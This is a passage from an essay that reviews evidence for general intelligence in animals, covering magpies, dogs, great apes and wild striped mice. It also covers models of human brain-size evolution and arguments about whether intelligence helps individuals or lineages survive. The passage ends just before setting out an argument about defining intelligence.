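Blackburn and colleagues compare their 41% with a figure of about 40% for people. The comparison makes the two species look more alike than they are, because the percentage depends on the number of tests. If all the tests in a battery correlate equally, a first component of 40% requires correlations of 0.39 when there are 42 tests but only 0.20 when there are four. Four unrelated tests would give a first component of at least 25%, and usually more in a small sample, because some correlations arise by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the scores among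 the birds 10,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the average loading on the first component lay between 0.01 and 0.58. The real average was 0.61, so the magpies' scores correlate more strongly than chance would usually produce, but only just.

The evidence from dogs is somewhat better. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 dogs on seven cognitive tasks, such as getting treats out of a wobbling toy and finding food in a box whose opening moved. They criticise earlier studies of dogs for not reporting whether dogs scored similarly when retested, and for rotating the factors in ways that can hide a general one. In their own study, they dropped measures that were inconsistent on retesting or that didn't load with the rest. The five remaining measures formed two groups, one of persistence, problem solving and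 memory, and the other of two learning tasks.

The two groups correlated at 0.47. Age could have produced this correlation, since old dogs tend to do worse on many tasks, but it was still 0.43 after the researchers controlled for age. In 72 dogs that took the tests again, a model with two domains under a general factor fitted the data better than a model with two unrelated domains or one with only a general factor.

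The general factor at the top adds less than it seems to, because with only two domains it just restates their correlation. A model that let the two domains correlate, with no factor above them, would fit exactly as well. The study therefore shows that dogs that do well in one domain tend to do well in the other, but it doesn't show why. One possible reason is that some dogs keep trying for food longer, which would help them in most of these tasks.

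### How unreliable tasks hide or mimic a general factor

Most animal studies give each task once, or over one short period. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, instead tested 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo every two weeks for a year and a half. The apes were chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. They could:

- follow a person's gaze towards the ceiling
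- choose a cup that rattled when a person shook it, because it had food inside
- work out from the silence of one cup that the food must be in the other
- choose seven pieces of food over five
- wait 20 seconds for two pellets instead of taking one immediately (in the second half of the study only).

By testing the apes repeatedly, the researchers could divide the variation in scores into lasting differences between apes, differences that came and went from one session to the next, and measurement error. Reliability, the share of the variation that isn't error, was around 0.75 for most tasks. More than 75% of the reliable variation was due to lasting differences, so an ape that was good at finding the food in August was usually still good at it the next spring.

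When choosing between five and seven pieces, the apes as a group picked the larger amount more often than chance at every stage, but the task's reliability was only about 0.5. A task can show that a species has an ability without reliably showing which individuals have more of it. If every ape is right about three times in four, a dozen choices are too few to tell a slightly better ape from a slightly worse one.

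Low reliability hides correlations, as Spearman realised. Suppose that two abilities have a true correlation of 0.5, and that the tasks measuring them have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.5. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

0.5 × √(0.75 × 0.5) = 0.31

With 43 animals, a correlation of this size has only about an even chance of being statistically significant. If both reliabilities were 0.2, the expected correlation would be 0.10, and a study of this size would probably miss it. So when a battery of tasks whose reliability hasn't been tested shows no general factor, the abilities may be unrelated or the tasks may be unreliable. Bohn and colleagues replaced a rule-switching task halfway through their study because its results were so unstable.

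Tests can also produce a general factor when there is no general ability. Suppose how much an ape wants the food accounts for 30% of the variance in every task, and the tasks have nothing else in common. Every pair of tasks will then correlate at 0.3. If an ape's appetite varies from day to day, testing on many days will reveal the problem. But if some apes always want the food more than others, the difference will look just like a stable difference in ability.

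Bohn and colleagues accept that this could explain some of their own results. They found one substantial correlation between tasks in the first half of the study, and the same one plus four more in the second half. They say lasting differences in attention or motivation might be responsible. Familiarity with testing might also contribute, since apes that had spent more of their lives taking part in research tended to do better.

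Gaze following was the exception, with correlations close to zero with most of the other tasks. In a follow-up, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 apes and combined the results with data from other tests of the same animals. Scores on nonsocial tasks had substantial positive correlations with one another, but scores on social tasks did not correlate with one another or with nonsocial scores.

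*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* reports a similar result for three social tasks in macaques, with correlations of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.16. If scores on social tasks aren't correlated, the magpies' second component may represent a single task largely unrelated to the others, rather than a social domain.

Poor measurement could again be part of the reason. The macaques' scores were differences between two conditions, and subtracting one noisy score from another usually gives an even noisier one. In *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody has built tests specifically to assess the different aspects of ape cognition.

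### The dispute over general intelligence in animals

It isn't obvious why a general ability would evolve. An animal that hides seeds needs to remember where it put them, and selection could improve that kind of memory without improving anything else. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) call general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle. They reviewed evidence from animals to find out whether only humans have general intelligence and, if not, what this implies for theories of how cognition evolved.

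According to the abstract of *The evolution of general intelligence*, recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in these animals, but researchers need to validate the inference from a psychometric g factor to general intelligence. The review appeared with 28 commentaries, and several of their objections are relevant to the studies described here.

One objection is the title of Arden and Zietsch's 2017 paper, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. As the previous section explained, sampling, mutualism and process overlap can all make every correlation positive. Bad health can do the same. If some of the animals in a study have parasites that make them sluggish, they will do worse than the others on almost everything. Arden and Zietsch also question what "general intelligence" means in this debate and have concerns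 about using the same kind of factor to rank whole species.

Another objection is that most animal tasks reward learning which cue leads to food, so a positive manifold might show only that the tasks share this associative learning. Bohn and colleagues' results are weak evidence against this in apes. Their animals did the same rewarded tasks for hundreds of trials, which gave them ample opportunity to improve through simple learning, but scores did not rise steadily across all the animals. The researchers still don't rule out an explanation based on learning.

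The objection is more serious because many test batteries are narrow. Blackburn and colleagues note that tests for animals other than primates seldom include social tasks, and that most tests for mice seem to depend on spatial ability. A strong first component might then partly reflect skill at one kind of task, as with the Cattell test's four similar puzzles.

Other critics disputed how general intelligence evolved. The cognitive buffer hypothesis, which is close to the survival view, holds that natural selection favours general intelligence directly because it helps animals cope with new or unpredictable conditions. Burkart and colleagues preferred an explanation based on social learning, in which animals acquire skills efficiently from others. They argued that large brains can evolve only in species that develop slowly and are likely to live a long time. Defenders of the buffer hypothesis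 cited the octopus as a counterexample, since it is intelligent but faces many predators.

*Future directions for studying the evolution of general intelligence* (2017), the authors' reply to the comments, describes them as partly incompatible and tries to turn the disagreements into testable predictions. Better tests of individual animals since then have not settled the matter. Positive correlations between scores on nonsocial tasks seem fairly common, but they are often weak, and nobody has shown that a single capacity causes them.

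### Striped mice in a dry summer

For natural selection to improve an ability, individuals must differ in it, offspring must inherit some of the difference, and the difference must affect survival or reproduction. *Individual differences in sociocognitive traits in semi‐free‐ranging rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* explains that the consistency of an animal's behaviour over time sets an upper limit on how heritable that behaviour can be. If a monkey's score today doesn't predict its score next month, the score doesn't reflect a stable trait that its offspring could inherit.

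Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, looked for a general factor in wild animals and then recorded which survived. The mice live in a South African semi-desert, where they must survive a dry summer with little food before they can breed. The researchers tested 143 adults and counted a mouse as a survivor if it was alive on 15 July, when the breeding season starts, and as dead if nobody had trapped or seen it for at least two months.

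| Task | Mice tested | Survival of better performers |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a moving spot of light | 122 | No clear difference |
| Pulling lids off wells to get food | 141 | Shorter |
| Pushing open a door to return to the nest | 135 | Longer |
| Learning which of two doors was unlocked | 87 | No clear difference |
| Switching when the other door was unlocked instead | 78 | Longer in males |
| Going round a transparent barrier to reach food | 63 | Longer |

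No general factor appeared. No correlation between tasks was significant. The first component accounted for 20.4% of the variance, while six unrelated measures would give at least 16.7%, and the barrier task didn't load positively on this component. A mouse's score on it did not predict how long the mouse lived. Rochais and colleagues conclude that particular abilities, not general intelligence, matter for survival in this population.

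However, the tasks may have been too crude to reveal a general factor. In the nest-door test, 122 of the 135 mice got the best possible score. Most mice never opened a lid, and most never looked at the spot of light. Measures like these can't separate individuals well, so a battery of them would probably fail to detect a general factor of moderate strength.

The links with survival are also uncertain. The researchers' table has 24 tests of whether a cognitive score, alone or in combination with sex, age or body mass, is related to survival. Each test has a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no connection, and results below 0.05 count as significant by convention. Four of the 24 were significant, with p-values between 0.033 and 0.045, while about one would be expected by chance.

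Some of these results depend on few animals. The result for opening the nest door comes from comparing the only 13 mice that failed at the first attempt with all the others. A second analysis of the door task gives a p-value of 0.044, but the test statistic reported with it corresponds to about 0.08 or more, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. The survival results for switching doors and going round the barrier come from 40 and 31 mice respectively. Mice that died early or avoided traps couldn't complete the door-learning and switching tasks, which required entering the traps on many different days.

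Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that ability always helps survival. Opening lids and opening the nest door were both meant to measure problem solving, but lid opening was associated with lower survival and door opening with higher survival. Rochais and colleagues suggest that the mice that opened lids may have been bolder, taking more risks to get food and so meeting more predators. Getting back to a nest quickly is more obviously useful to a small animal in the open. This explanation seems plausible, but it means that the lid test may have measured boldness or hunger more than intelligence.

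In an earlier study of striped mice, females that responded faster to a predator-like stimulus survived better, as did males with better spatial memory. Males usually leave home to find mates, so remembering places may matter more to them. If these results hold up, an ability's value can differ even between males and females of the same species in the same place.

### When ability costs more than it brings

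Survival to the breeding season is only part of fitness. An animal's expected number of offspring in a season is its chance of surviving to breed multiplied by the number of young it has if it does. A cautious animal with an 80% chance of surviving to have six young averages 4.8 offspring. A less cautious one with a 60% chance of surviving to have nine averages 5.4, so selection would favour it even though it is more likely to die.

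Few studies measure reproduction, and their results are mixed. Some early studies of birds found that better problem solvers laid more eggs or mated more successfully. Ashton and colleagues reported in 2018 that cognitive performance affected fitness in Western Australian magpies. In male spotted bowerbirds, the first component of a test battery accounted for 44% of the variance in scores, but test performance was not associated with mating success.

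In a 2018 study, Joah Madden and colleagues tested pheasants on a reversal task before releasing them into the wild. The birds that were slow to reverse what they had learned survived longer. Rochais and colleagues found the opposite in male mice. A possible explanation is that flexibility helps when conditions keep changing, while a bird in more stable surroundings does better to stick to a habit that works.

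But the two studies may not have measured the same thing. The mice in South Africa had only one reversal, while Flaim and Blaisdell's pigeons had several. The pigeons' performance on the first two reversals had no significant correlation with their performance on later ones, but it was consistent across the third, fourth and fifth. An animal's performance on its first reversal may depend on how strongly it learned the original rule, while its performance on later ones may depend on whether it has worked out that the rules keep changing.

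A more basic weakness of these field studies is that researchers don't control which animals are good at a task, so something else, such as boldness or good health, could affect both test performance and survival. Breeding experiments avoid part of this problem. If researchers breed animals for one ability over many generations and another trait also changes in the descendants, the two traits are probably connected.

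Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning and reported in 2003 that, when food was short, larvae from these lines competed less well than larvae from unselected lines. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. They reported in 2013 that large-brained females did better on a learning task that involved numbers, but that the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

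These drawbacks may explain why animals don't keep evolving to learn faster. Nervous tissue needs a lot of energy, and an animal that uses more energy on its brain has less for growth, digestion or eggs. The drawbacks may outweigh the benefits in a laboratory with plentiful food and few decisions to make, but the balance could be different in a stream full of predators. Breeding experiments show that a trade-off exists under their own conditions, but not how often it matters in the wild. The guppy experiment also selected for brain size rather than learning, and a larger brain could change many things besides learning.

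### Test scores, long lives and small families

The best evidence that higher intelligence test scores go with longer survival comes from studies of people. In 1947, Scotland tested its 11-year-olds nationwide. In a large study published in 2017, Catherine Calvin and colleagues followed these children into old age and found that those who had scored higher were less likely to die of heart disease, stroke, respiratory disease and several other major causes.

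A comfortable home could explain the connection, and so could an illness in infancy that lowers a child's score and shortens its life. Researchers try to remove such effects by comparing children from similar backgrounds. In the Scottish data, allowing for social class in childhood weakened the connection only slightly, so class is unlikely to explain all of it. However, class was measured by the father's occupation, which is a rough measure of what a home provides.

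Allowing for smoking and adult social position has a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. If people with higher scores gave up cigarettes because they were quicker to understand the danger, comparing smokers only with other smokers would remove one of the ways ability protects people. The result would understate how much ability helps. But if rich parents raised both a child's score and its chance of a safe office job, failing to allow for the job would overstate how much ability helps. Researchers often can't tell which of these has happened.

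Even if ability lengthens human lives, it may not increase fitness. Most deaths in the Scottish study occurred long after people had finished having children. Someone who avoids a heart attack at 65 lives longer but usually has no more children, although they may help their grandchildren do well.

In many modern populations, women who stay in education longer have children later and have fewer of them. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that DNA differences associated with longer education had become slightly rarer in Iceland over several decades, because people who carried them had fewer children. In such a population, a higher test score could predict both a longer life and fewer children.

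The pattern isn't universal. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay reported in 2019 that among Swedish men born in the 1950s and 1960s, those who scored higher on the army's tests had more children on average. Whether high scorers have more or fewer children therefore seems to depend on factors such as contraception, the cost of housing and who finds a partner, all of which can change within a lifetime. These results are weak evidence about fitness among hunter-gatherers, for whom food and infectious disease probably mattered far more.

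This matters for the survival view because its supporters often treat survival, fitness and acquiring resources as if they were one goal. The human evidence gives some support to the claim that ability helps individuals stay alive, but no general support to the claim that it raises fitness. The animal evidence suggests that each ability is a net advantage in some environments and a net disadvantage in others.

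These studies also don't show that intelligence consists in serving survival. Researchers first measured ability by how well an animal or person did a task, and found out separately who lived or bred. This allowed Madden and colleagues to discover that pheasants quicker to learn the new rule died sooner. If intelligence meant whatever keeps an animal alive, the slower learners would count as more intelligent. A defender of the survival view could reply that learning helped the pheasants' ancestors, even if it harmed these birds. But that is a claim about why the ability evolved, and following one generation of birds after their release can't settle it.

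## Comparisons between species and the fossil record

To find out why human intelligence evolved, biologists compare living species, measure fossil skulls and build mathematical models. They mostly study brain size because fossils preserve skulls but not behaviour. However, brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence.

Brain size in our lineage has roughly tripled over the past four million years, to about 1.3 kg in modern women. Klotz notes that the brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body needs at rest. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) explains that fast brain growth in childhood probably delays body growth, so human children stay small and vulnerable for longer than other young apes. Presumably large brains brought benefits that made up for these disadvantages. If we knew which problems large brains helped to solve,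 we could say whether they served the individual, the group or both.

### Four problems that a large brain might solve

- Finding food. An animal that remembers where fruit ripens each month eats better than one that searches at random. *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* (2014) describes a view that early primates fed on insects, nectar and flowers at the ends of small branches. These foods are rich in calories but scattered and unreliable.
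- Living in a group. An animal may need to cooperate with others and keep track of who gets on with whom.
- Outwitting rivals. A clever animal can deceive others, avoid being deceived, and form alliances. Its rivals then do better if they become cleverer too, so brains might grow in an arms race.
- Learning from others. If older animals know how to open nuts or make tools, a young one with a good memory can pick up skills it would never have invented.

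Different skills benefit different animals. Skill at finding food helps an animal even if it lives alone. Cooperation can help everyone who takes part. Outwitting rivals helps one animal or alliance at the expense of others, often in the same group. Skills learned from others help the learner, and may also help a parent who teaches its young.

### Group size or diet

In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, tend to live in larger groups. One reason might be that the number of relationships grows faster than the size of the group. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs of animals, and a group of 50 contains 1,225.

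Alex DeCasien and colleagues challenged this in 2017 with a larger sample of primates. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size and that several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Ancestry matters because related species are not independent evidence. If ten monkey species all inherited large brains and a taste for fruit from one ancestor, they provide little more evidence than one species would.

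The diet result could mean that finding fruit requires a good memory. But fruit also supplies more usable energy than leaves, so a fruit diet may have made large brains possible without being the reason they were useful.

Later analyses give some support to both sides. In *Why big brains?* (2021), diet appears in every best-fitting model of primate brain size, but whole-brain size is also linked to two measures of social life. In carnivores, ecological factors seem to matter more. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022).

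Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) combined 44 published analyses. Social life was consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. Absolute and relative brain size can rank species in opposite orders. Suppose 100 kg mammals usually have 250 g brains and 3 kg mammals usually have 25 g brains. A 100 kg ape with a 500 g brain has twice the usual amount, while a 3 kg monkey with a 60 g brain has 2.4 times the usual amount.

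Different parts of the brain may also have evolved in response to different problems. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) uses the distance a primate travels each day as a measure of how hard it is to find food, and population density as a measure of social demands. Distance predicted the size of the whole brain better than density did. For the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain, the two had about the same influence. This is a hint that no single problem shaped the whole brain, though the sizes of all the parts measured were strongly correlated.

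None of these correlations shows what caused what. Large groups might favour large brains, or brains that grew for other reasons might allow animals to live in large groups. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, add that the causes in other primates may not be the causes in humans. They also point out that human brain expansion happened only once, so nobody can check an explanation of it against other cases.

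### An energy budget for the human brain

McElreath compares the problem to racing cars. It would be hard to understand their design by correlating engine size with weight and shape. An engineer would use physics to calculate which combination of parts performs best.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried something similar. Their model works like this:

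1. A female's body has three kinds of tissue: brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each costs energy to grow and to maintain.
2. Her brain spends some of its energy on learning and remembering skills.
3. Her skills help her to overcome challenges, and success brings in energy. A young child who fails can still get energy through her mother.
4. She uses the energy to grow, to maintain her body and to have offspring.
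5. Her genes determine how she divides the energy for growth among the three tissues at each age. If a rare mutant with a different schedule would have more offspring over her life, her schedule spreads. The calculation repeats until no mutant can do better.

Figures for the energy needed to maintain brain tissue come from measurements. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses 313 megajoules a year for a kilogram of brain and 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. At those rates, maintaining a 1.3 kg brain takes as much energy as maintaining about 14 kg of the rest of the body.

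The model has four kinds of challenge:

| Challenge | Example | What determines the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Looking for food alone | The environment |
| Cooperative | Looking for food with a partner | The environment |
| Between individuals | Outsmarting another person | The rival's skill |
| Between groups | Two people outsmarting another two | The rivals' combined skill |

The chance of success is

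C / (C + D)

where C is the competence of the person or pair, which rises with skill, and D is the difficulty. In a simplified version, competence equals skill and partners' skills add up. A woman with a skill of 2 who faces an ecological challenge of difficulty 1 succeeds 67% of the time. Raising her skill to 3 raises this to 75%.

Now suppose she has a partner with a skill of 2. Together they succeed 80% of the time, and raising her own skill to 3 improves this only to 83%. Since she gains less from her own skill, growing a large brain is less worth the energy. Cooperation also makes smaller brains evolve in the full model, because people can rely on their partners' skills.

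In competition, by contrast, if she and a rival both have a skill of 2, each wins half the time. If she alone improves to 3, she wins 60% of the time, so a larger brain may be worth the extra food it requires. But once everyone has improved to 3, each again wins half the time, and they all need more food than before.

González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with many mixes of challenges to find the one that best matched the average adult woman's brain and body. The best mix was about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. It produced a brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kg, and roughly the right ages for childhood and adolescence. When competition between individuals was common, either brains were too large and bodies too small, or energy became so hard to get that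 growing a brain was not worthwhile.

In the model behind these percentages, cooperation and competition between groups both make the brain smaller, so the 30% figure does not mean that cooperation explains 30% of the human brain. The growth comes from ecological challenges. With the same settings, these alone can produce brains and bodies on the scale of Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours. The best mix includes social challenges because they bring brain size down to the human level.

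In the model, human-sized brains also evolved only when a young person who was already skilled could keep gaining from further learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, because a child surrounded by knowledgeable adults doesn't run out of useful things to learn. McElreath regards this as speculative, since the model contains no culture. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues model cultural learning explicitly. They propose that selection favoured large brains for storing and managing information, whether an animal learned it alone or from others.

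### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that skills are equally useful for every kind of challenge, which critics of general intelligence would dispute. In the model, a woman who gets better at finding roots also gets better at outsmarting a neighbour. Because the model assumes a general ability, it can't provide evidence that one evolved.

The model also assumes that a person's skill doesn't affect their risk of death, and that intelligence helps only by bringing in energy. This fits a view of intelligence as a tool for gaining resources, but the model can't test whether intelligence is a tool for staying alive.

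The model's values may also have favored the ecological hypothesis. González-Forero and Gardner could not set all of them from measurements. They chose some of the rest because those values gave realistic human growth when all the challenges were ecological, and then used the same values to compare the hypotheses. Values that suited a social explanation might have given a different best mix of challenges. McElreath also points out that some results depend on details such as how skill translates into reproductive success, and that a model of humans has no clear implications for other species.

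In 2024, González-Forero used a new method to follow brain size from one evolutionary step to the next, where the earlier work had found only the end point. He concluded that selection did not directly favor larger brains. It acted only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the egg-containing sacs that determine fertility in the model, and larger brains evolved because brain growth was genetically linked to having more follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain a by-product of selection for fertility.

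Intelligence could still have been useful without being selected directly. In the model, a larger brain helps a woman to get energy, which she needs to produce follicles. Follicles are the only trait under direct selection because the model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on them.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model's predictions with fossils. The predicted path to modern humans fits fairly well. But in the model, the ancestors of Neanderthals reach their final brain size much too soon, and the brain size of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, fluctuates between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before stabilizing. The model also implies that modern humans worked with others for 40% of the time they spent getting food, twice the share for Neanderthals, but there is hardly any evidence to check this against. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the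 comparison as a first illustration, and a systematic test of rival models is still to come.

Fossils also show why relative brain size can mislead. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) compared human fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of past climates. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, while other variables predicted brain size. If a cold climate favours heavier bodies, relative brain size can fall even if the brain stays the same size.

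### Helping relatives, partners and groups

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a woman with a mutation for a larger brain may help her partners, but they are always ordinary members of the population who don't carry the mutation, so her help does nothing to spread it. In real human groups, many partners would have been relatives, who might have carried the mutation too.

William Hamilton showed in 1964 how this can make helping evolve. Suppose that a gene makes its carrier help a relative. The carrier loses c offspring on average, the relative gains b, and the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor is r. The gene spreads if

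rb > c

Relatedness, r, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose that a person who shows someone else where to find water has 0.1 fewer offspring as a result, and the other person has 0.3 more. Multiplied by r, the benefit to the gene is 0.15 if the other person is a full sister, which is more than the 0.1 lost, but less than 0.04 if she is a first cousin.

Unrelated animals can also gain from helping if the help is returned, as Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Suppose two partners help each other whenever they meet, and each loses 1 unit by giving help and gains 3 by receiving it. Each then gains a net 2 units per meeting. A cheat who takes help and gives none gains 3 once, and then the partner stops helping. If the chance of another meeting is always w, the partners can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings, so helping is better than cheating if 2/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3. In general,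 helping is better if wb > c, where b is the gain from receiving help and c is the loss from giving it. Animals must also recognise one another and remember who cheated, which may be one reason why social life favours intelligence.

Neither explanation needs animals to act for the good of the group. This matters because helping a group can leave the helpers worse off than those who do nothing. Suppose ten people can each spend 1 unit of effort to produce 5 units of food, which all ten share equally. If everyone helps, each person gains 4 units after subtracting the effort. If one person does nothing while the others work, that person gains 4.5 and the others gain 3.5. The idler always does better than the helpers in the same group, so idling will spread unless something prevents it, even though everyone gets nothing if all of them idle.

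Helping can still spread if helpers mostly live with other helpers. In the extreme case where half the groups contain only helpers and the rest only idlers, helpers average 4 and idlers 0. Helpers can end up together by living with relatives. Whether a trait that benefits groups can evolve depends on how people sort themselves into groups, not just on the size of the benefit.

A group can also benefit from a trait that evolved for another reason. The biologist George Williams pointed out in 1966 that a herd of deer may escape predators because each deer evolved to save itself by running fast. If one monkey remembers where the figs are, the others may follow it and eat too, but that doesn't show that its memory evolved to feed them.

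Writers who say that intelligence serves "the individual or the group" often overlook cases where the interests of the two conflict. If brains grew because people were outwitting their neighbours, intelligence helped the individual but left the group with more brain tissue to feed and no extra food. If brains grew because groups competed, intelligence helped one group at another's expense. The evidence from diet and the energy-budget model suggests that brains grew mainly because individuals needed food, but it is not strong enough to rule out the other explanations.

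### Whether intelligent lineages last

Klotz doubts that general intelligence helps a species to last, partly because lineages without it have existed far longer than *Homo sapiens*. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as humans. Sharks go back more than 400 million years, and cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, go back at least 2.7 billion.

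These comparisons are between one species, humans, and whole lineages. "Sharks" covers hundreds of living species and many more extinct ones, and no single species of shark is 400 million years old. We could equally compare sharks with the vertebrate lineage that includes humans, which is about as old. Our species also hasn't died out, so its age so far isn't its full lifespan. The fact that it is younger than horseshoe crabs doesn't show that it is worse at surviving.

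Klotz also chose his examples because they had survived, as he acknowledges. Suppose that a million lineages without general intelligence each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting 400 million years, and that a single generally intelligent lineage had the same chance but appeared 300,000 years ago. About ten of the million would last that long. A biologist today would then see about ten very old lineages without general intelligence and one young lineage with it, even though intelligence made no difference to survival.

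He replies that some lineages without general intelligence have lasted extraordinarily long, and no generally intelligent one has. This is true, and it shows that a lineage can last without general intelligence. To find out whether intelligence makes a lineage more or less likely to last, we would need to know how many lineages of each kind died out.

Mass extinctions seem to offer a better test, because many species face the same disaster. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species disappeared. Klotz reports that the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammals survived with modest brains, which grew larger afterwards as mammals moved into ways of life left vacant by the dinosaurs.

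He thinks it significant that palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive. But a study can't show that a trait made no difference unless it measures the trait. Large animals also tend to have large brains and were especially likely to die, which could easily have hidden any benefit of having a large brain relative to body size. Klotz also accepts that no animal alive at the time was intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid, let alone stop it.

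### Which large mammals survived

In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) studied the wave of extinctions between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, which killed off mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large mammals. They measured brain size in 50 extinct and 291 living species, allowing for body size. Because brains rot, they used the volume of the space inside the skull.

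Living mammals had brains 83% larger on average than extinct mammals of the same weight. The difference fell to 53% when the researchers accounted for the broad group each species belonged to, such as carnivores or primates, and to 14% when they accounted for the full family tree. Brain size also improved predictions of which species died out, although body size remained the most important factor.

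The drop from 83% to 14% suggests that much of the difference is between branches of the family tree. Sloths and marsupials have small brains for their size, and their largest species went extinct. The largest extinct sloth in the data weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the largest living member of the same order, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kg. Elephants have large brains, and some very large species survive. But sloths and elephants also differ in where they lived, how fast they moved and how long they had lived alongside humans. The 14% figure is therefore the more cautious estimate, and it still counts against the idea that large brains generally make extinction more likely.

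This extinction differed from ordinary mass extinctions. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* notes that very few species of small land animals and sea creatures died out, and that most current work accepts that humans contributed. A large brain may help an elephant avoid hunters or remember distant water, but it might not help the elephant survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact. Relative brain size is also not the same as general intelligence. The finding weakens Klotz's argument about extinction but doesn't show that human intelligence will help humans last.

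### Longer lives and slower breeding

Klotz uses two other studies to argue that large brains help individuals and harm species. In 2007 Daniel Sol and colleagues reported that birds with larger brains for their size died at lower rates. In 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues reported that larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

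Both results could be true of the same animal. Suppose disease kills 90% of a population. A species whose numbers can double every two years will recover in about seven years, while one that needs 20 years to double will take about 66. A second disaster is much more likely to strike before the slow breeder recovers, even if its adults live longer.

But one study was about birds and the other about mammals, so together they don't show that the same trait has both effects in the same species. The mammal study also used present-day threats, many of which come from hunting and habitat destruction. Slow breeding makes these threats worse, but we may learn little from them about how species died out before humans.

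More recent work on primates suggests that longer lives may compensate for slower breeding. *Slowly but Surely* (2025) reports that young primates are more likely to survive in species with larger brains, although they take longer to grow up. Brain size had about twice the effect of body size. The same paper cites evidence that larger-brained primates and birds have more stable populations, which should make them less likely to die out. Dembitzer and colleagues also note that slow breeding did not stop large-brained mammals from surviving more often.

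*Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017) describes the cognitive buffer hypothesis as the best-supported explanation of why larger-brained birds live longer. But longevity might also help explain brain size, since Burkart and colleagues argue that only species likely to live long can evolve large brains.

### Threats that humans create

Klotz also argues, without relying on old lineages or brain sizes, that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, and they may soon be able to engineer deadly diseases. He attributes the danger to general intelligence itself, because the reasoning used to develop a new medicine can also be used to develop a new weapon. He therefore expects AGI to pose the same danger even if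 its goals match ours.

Some evidence suggests that intelligence in our lineage was dangerous to other species long before modern weapons. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) found that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of humans and their extinct relatives grew. Vegetation was changing too, so larger brains may not have been the cause. If early humans did drive carnivores to extinction, perhaps by taking their prey, this would have helped the humans.

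Organisms without general intelligence can also ruin their own surroundings. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. They multiplied to about 6,000, stripped the island of lichen, and crashed to 42 after a hard winter. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life at the time. Humans seem to be the first organisms that could do such damage to themselves everywhere at once, and the first that can foresee it.

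Foresight may help a species avoid extinction. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which horseshoe crabs cannot do. Klotz calls the hope that intelligence will prevent extinction the most compelling objection to his view, but he thinks that humans create dangers faster than they learn to control them. He may be right, though nuclear weapons have existed for only a few decades, which is too short a time to tell. Intelligence is also not the only cause of the danger, since governments built these weapons because they feared and competed with one another.

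Even if Klotz is right about the danger, the survival view could still be right about how intelligence evolved, since natural selection doesn't depend on what a trait leads to 100,000 years later. A nuclear war that wiped out humanity next year wouldn't change why large brains spread among people who gathered roots and hunted game half a million years ago.

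## Whether what intelligence evolved for settles what it is

Even if we knew exactly why human brains grew, we would need a further argument to get from there to a definition of intelligence. Supporters of the survival view seldom write this argument out, but it seems to go like this:

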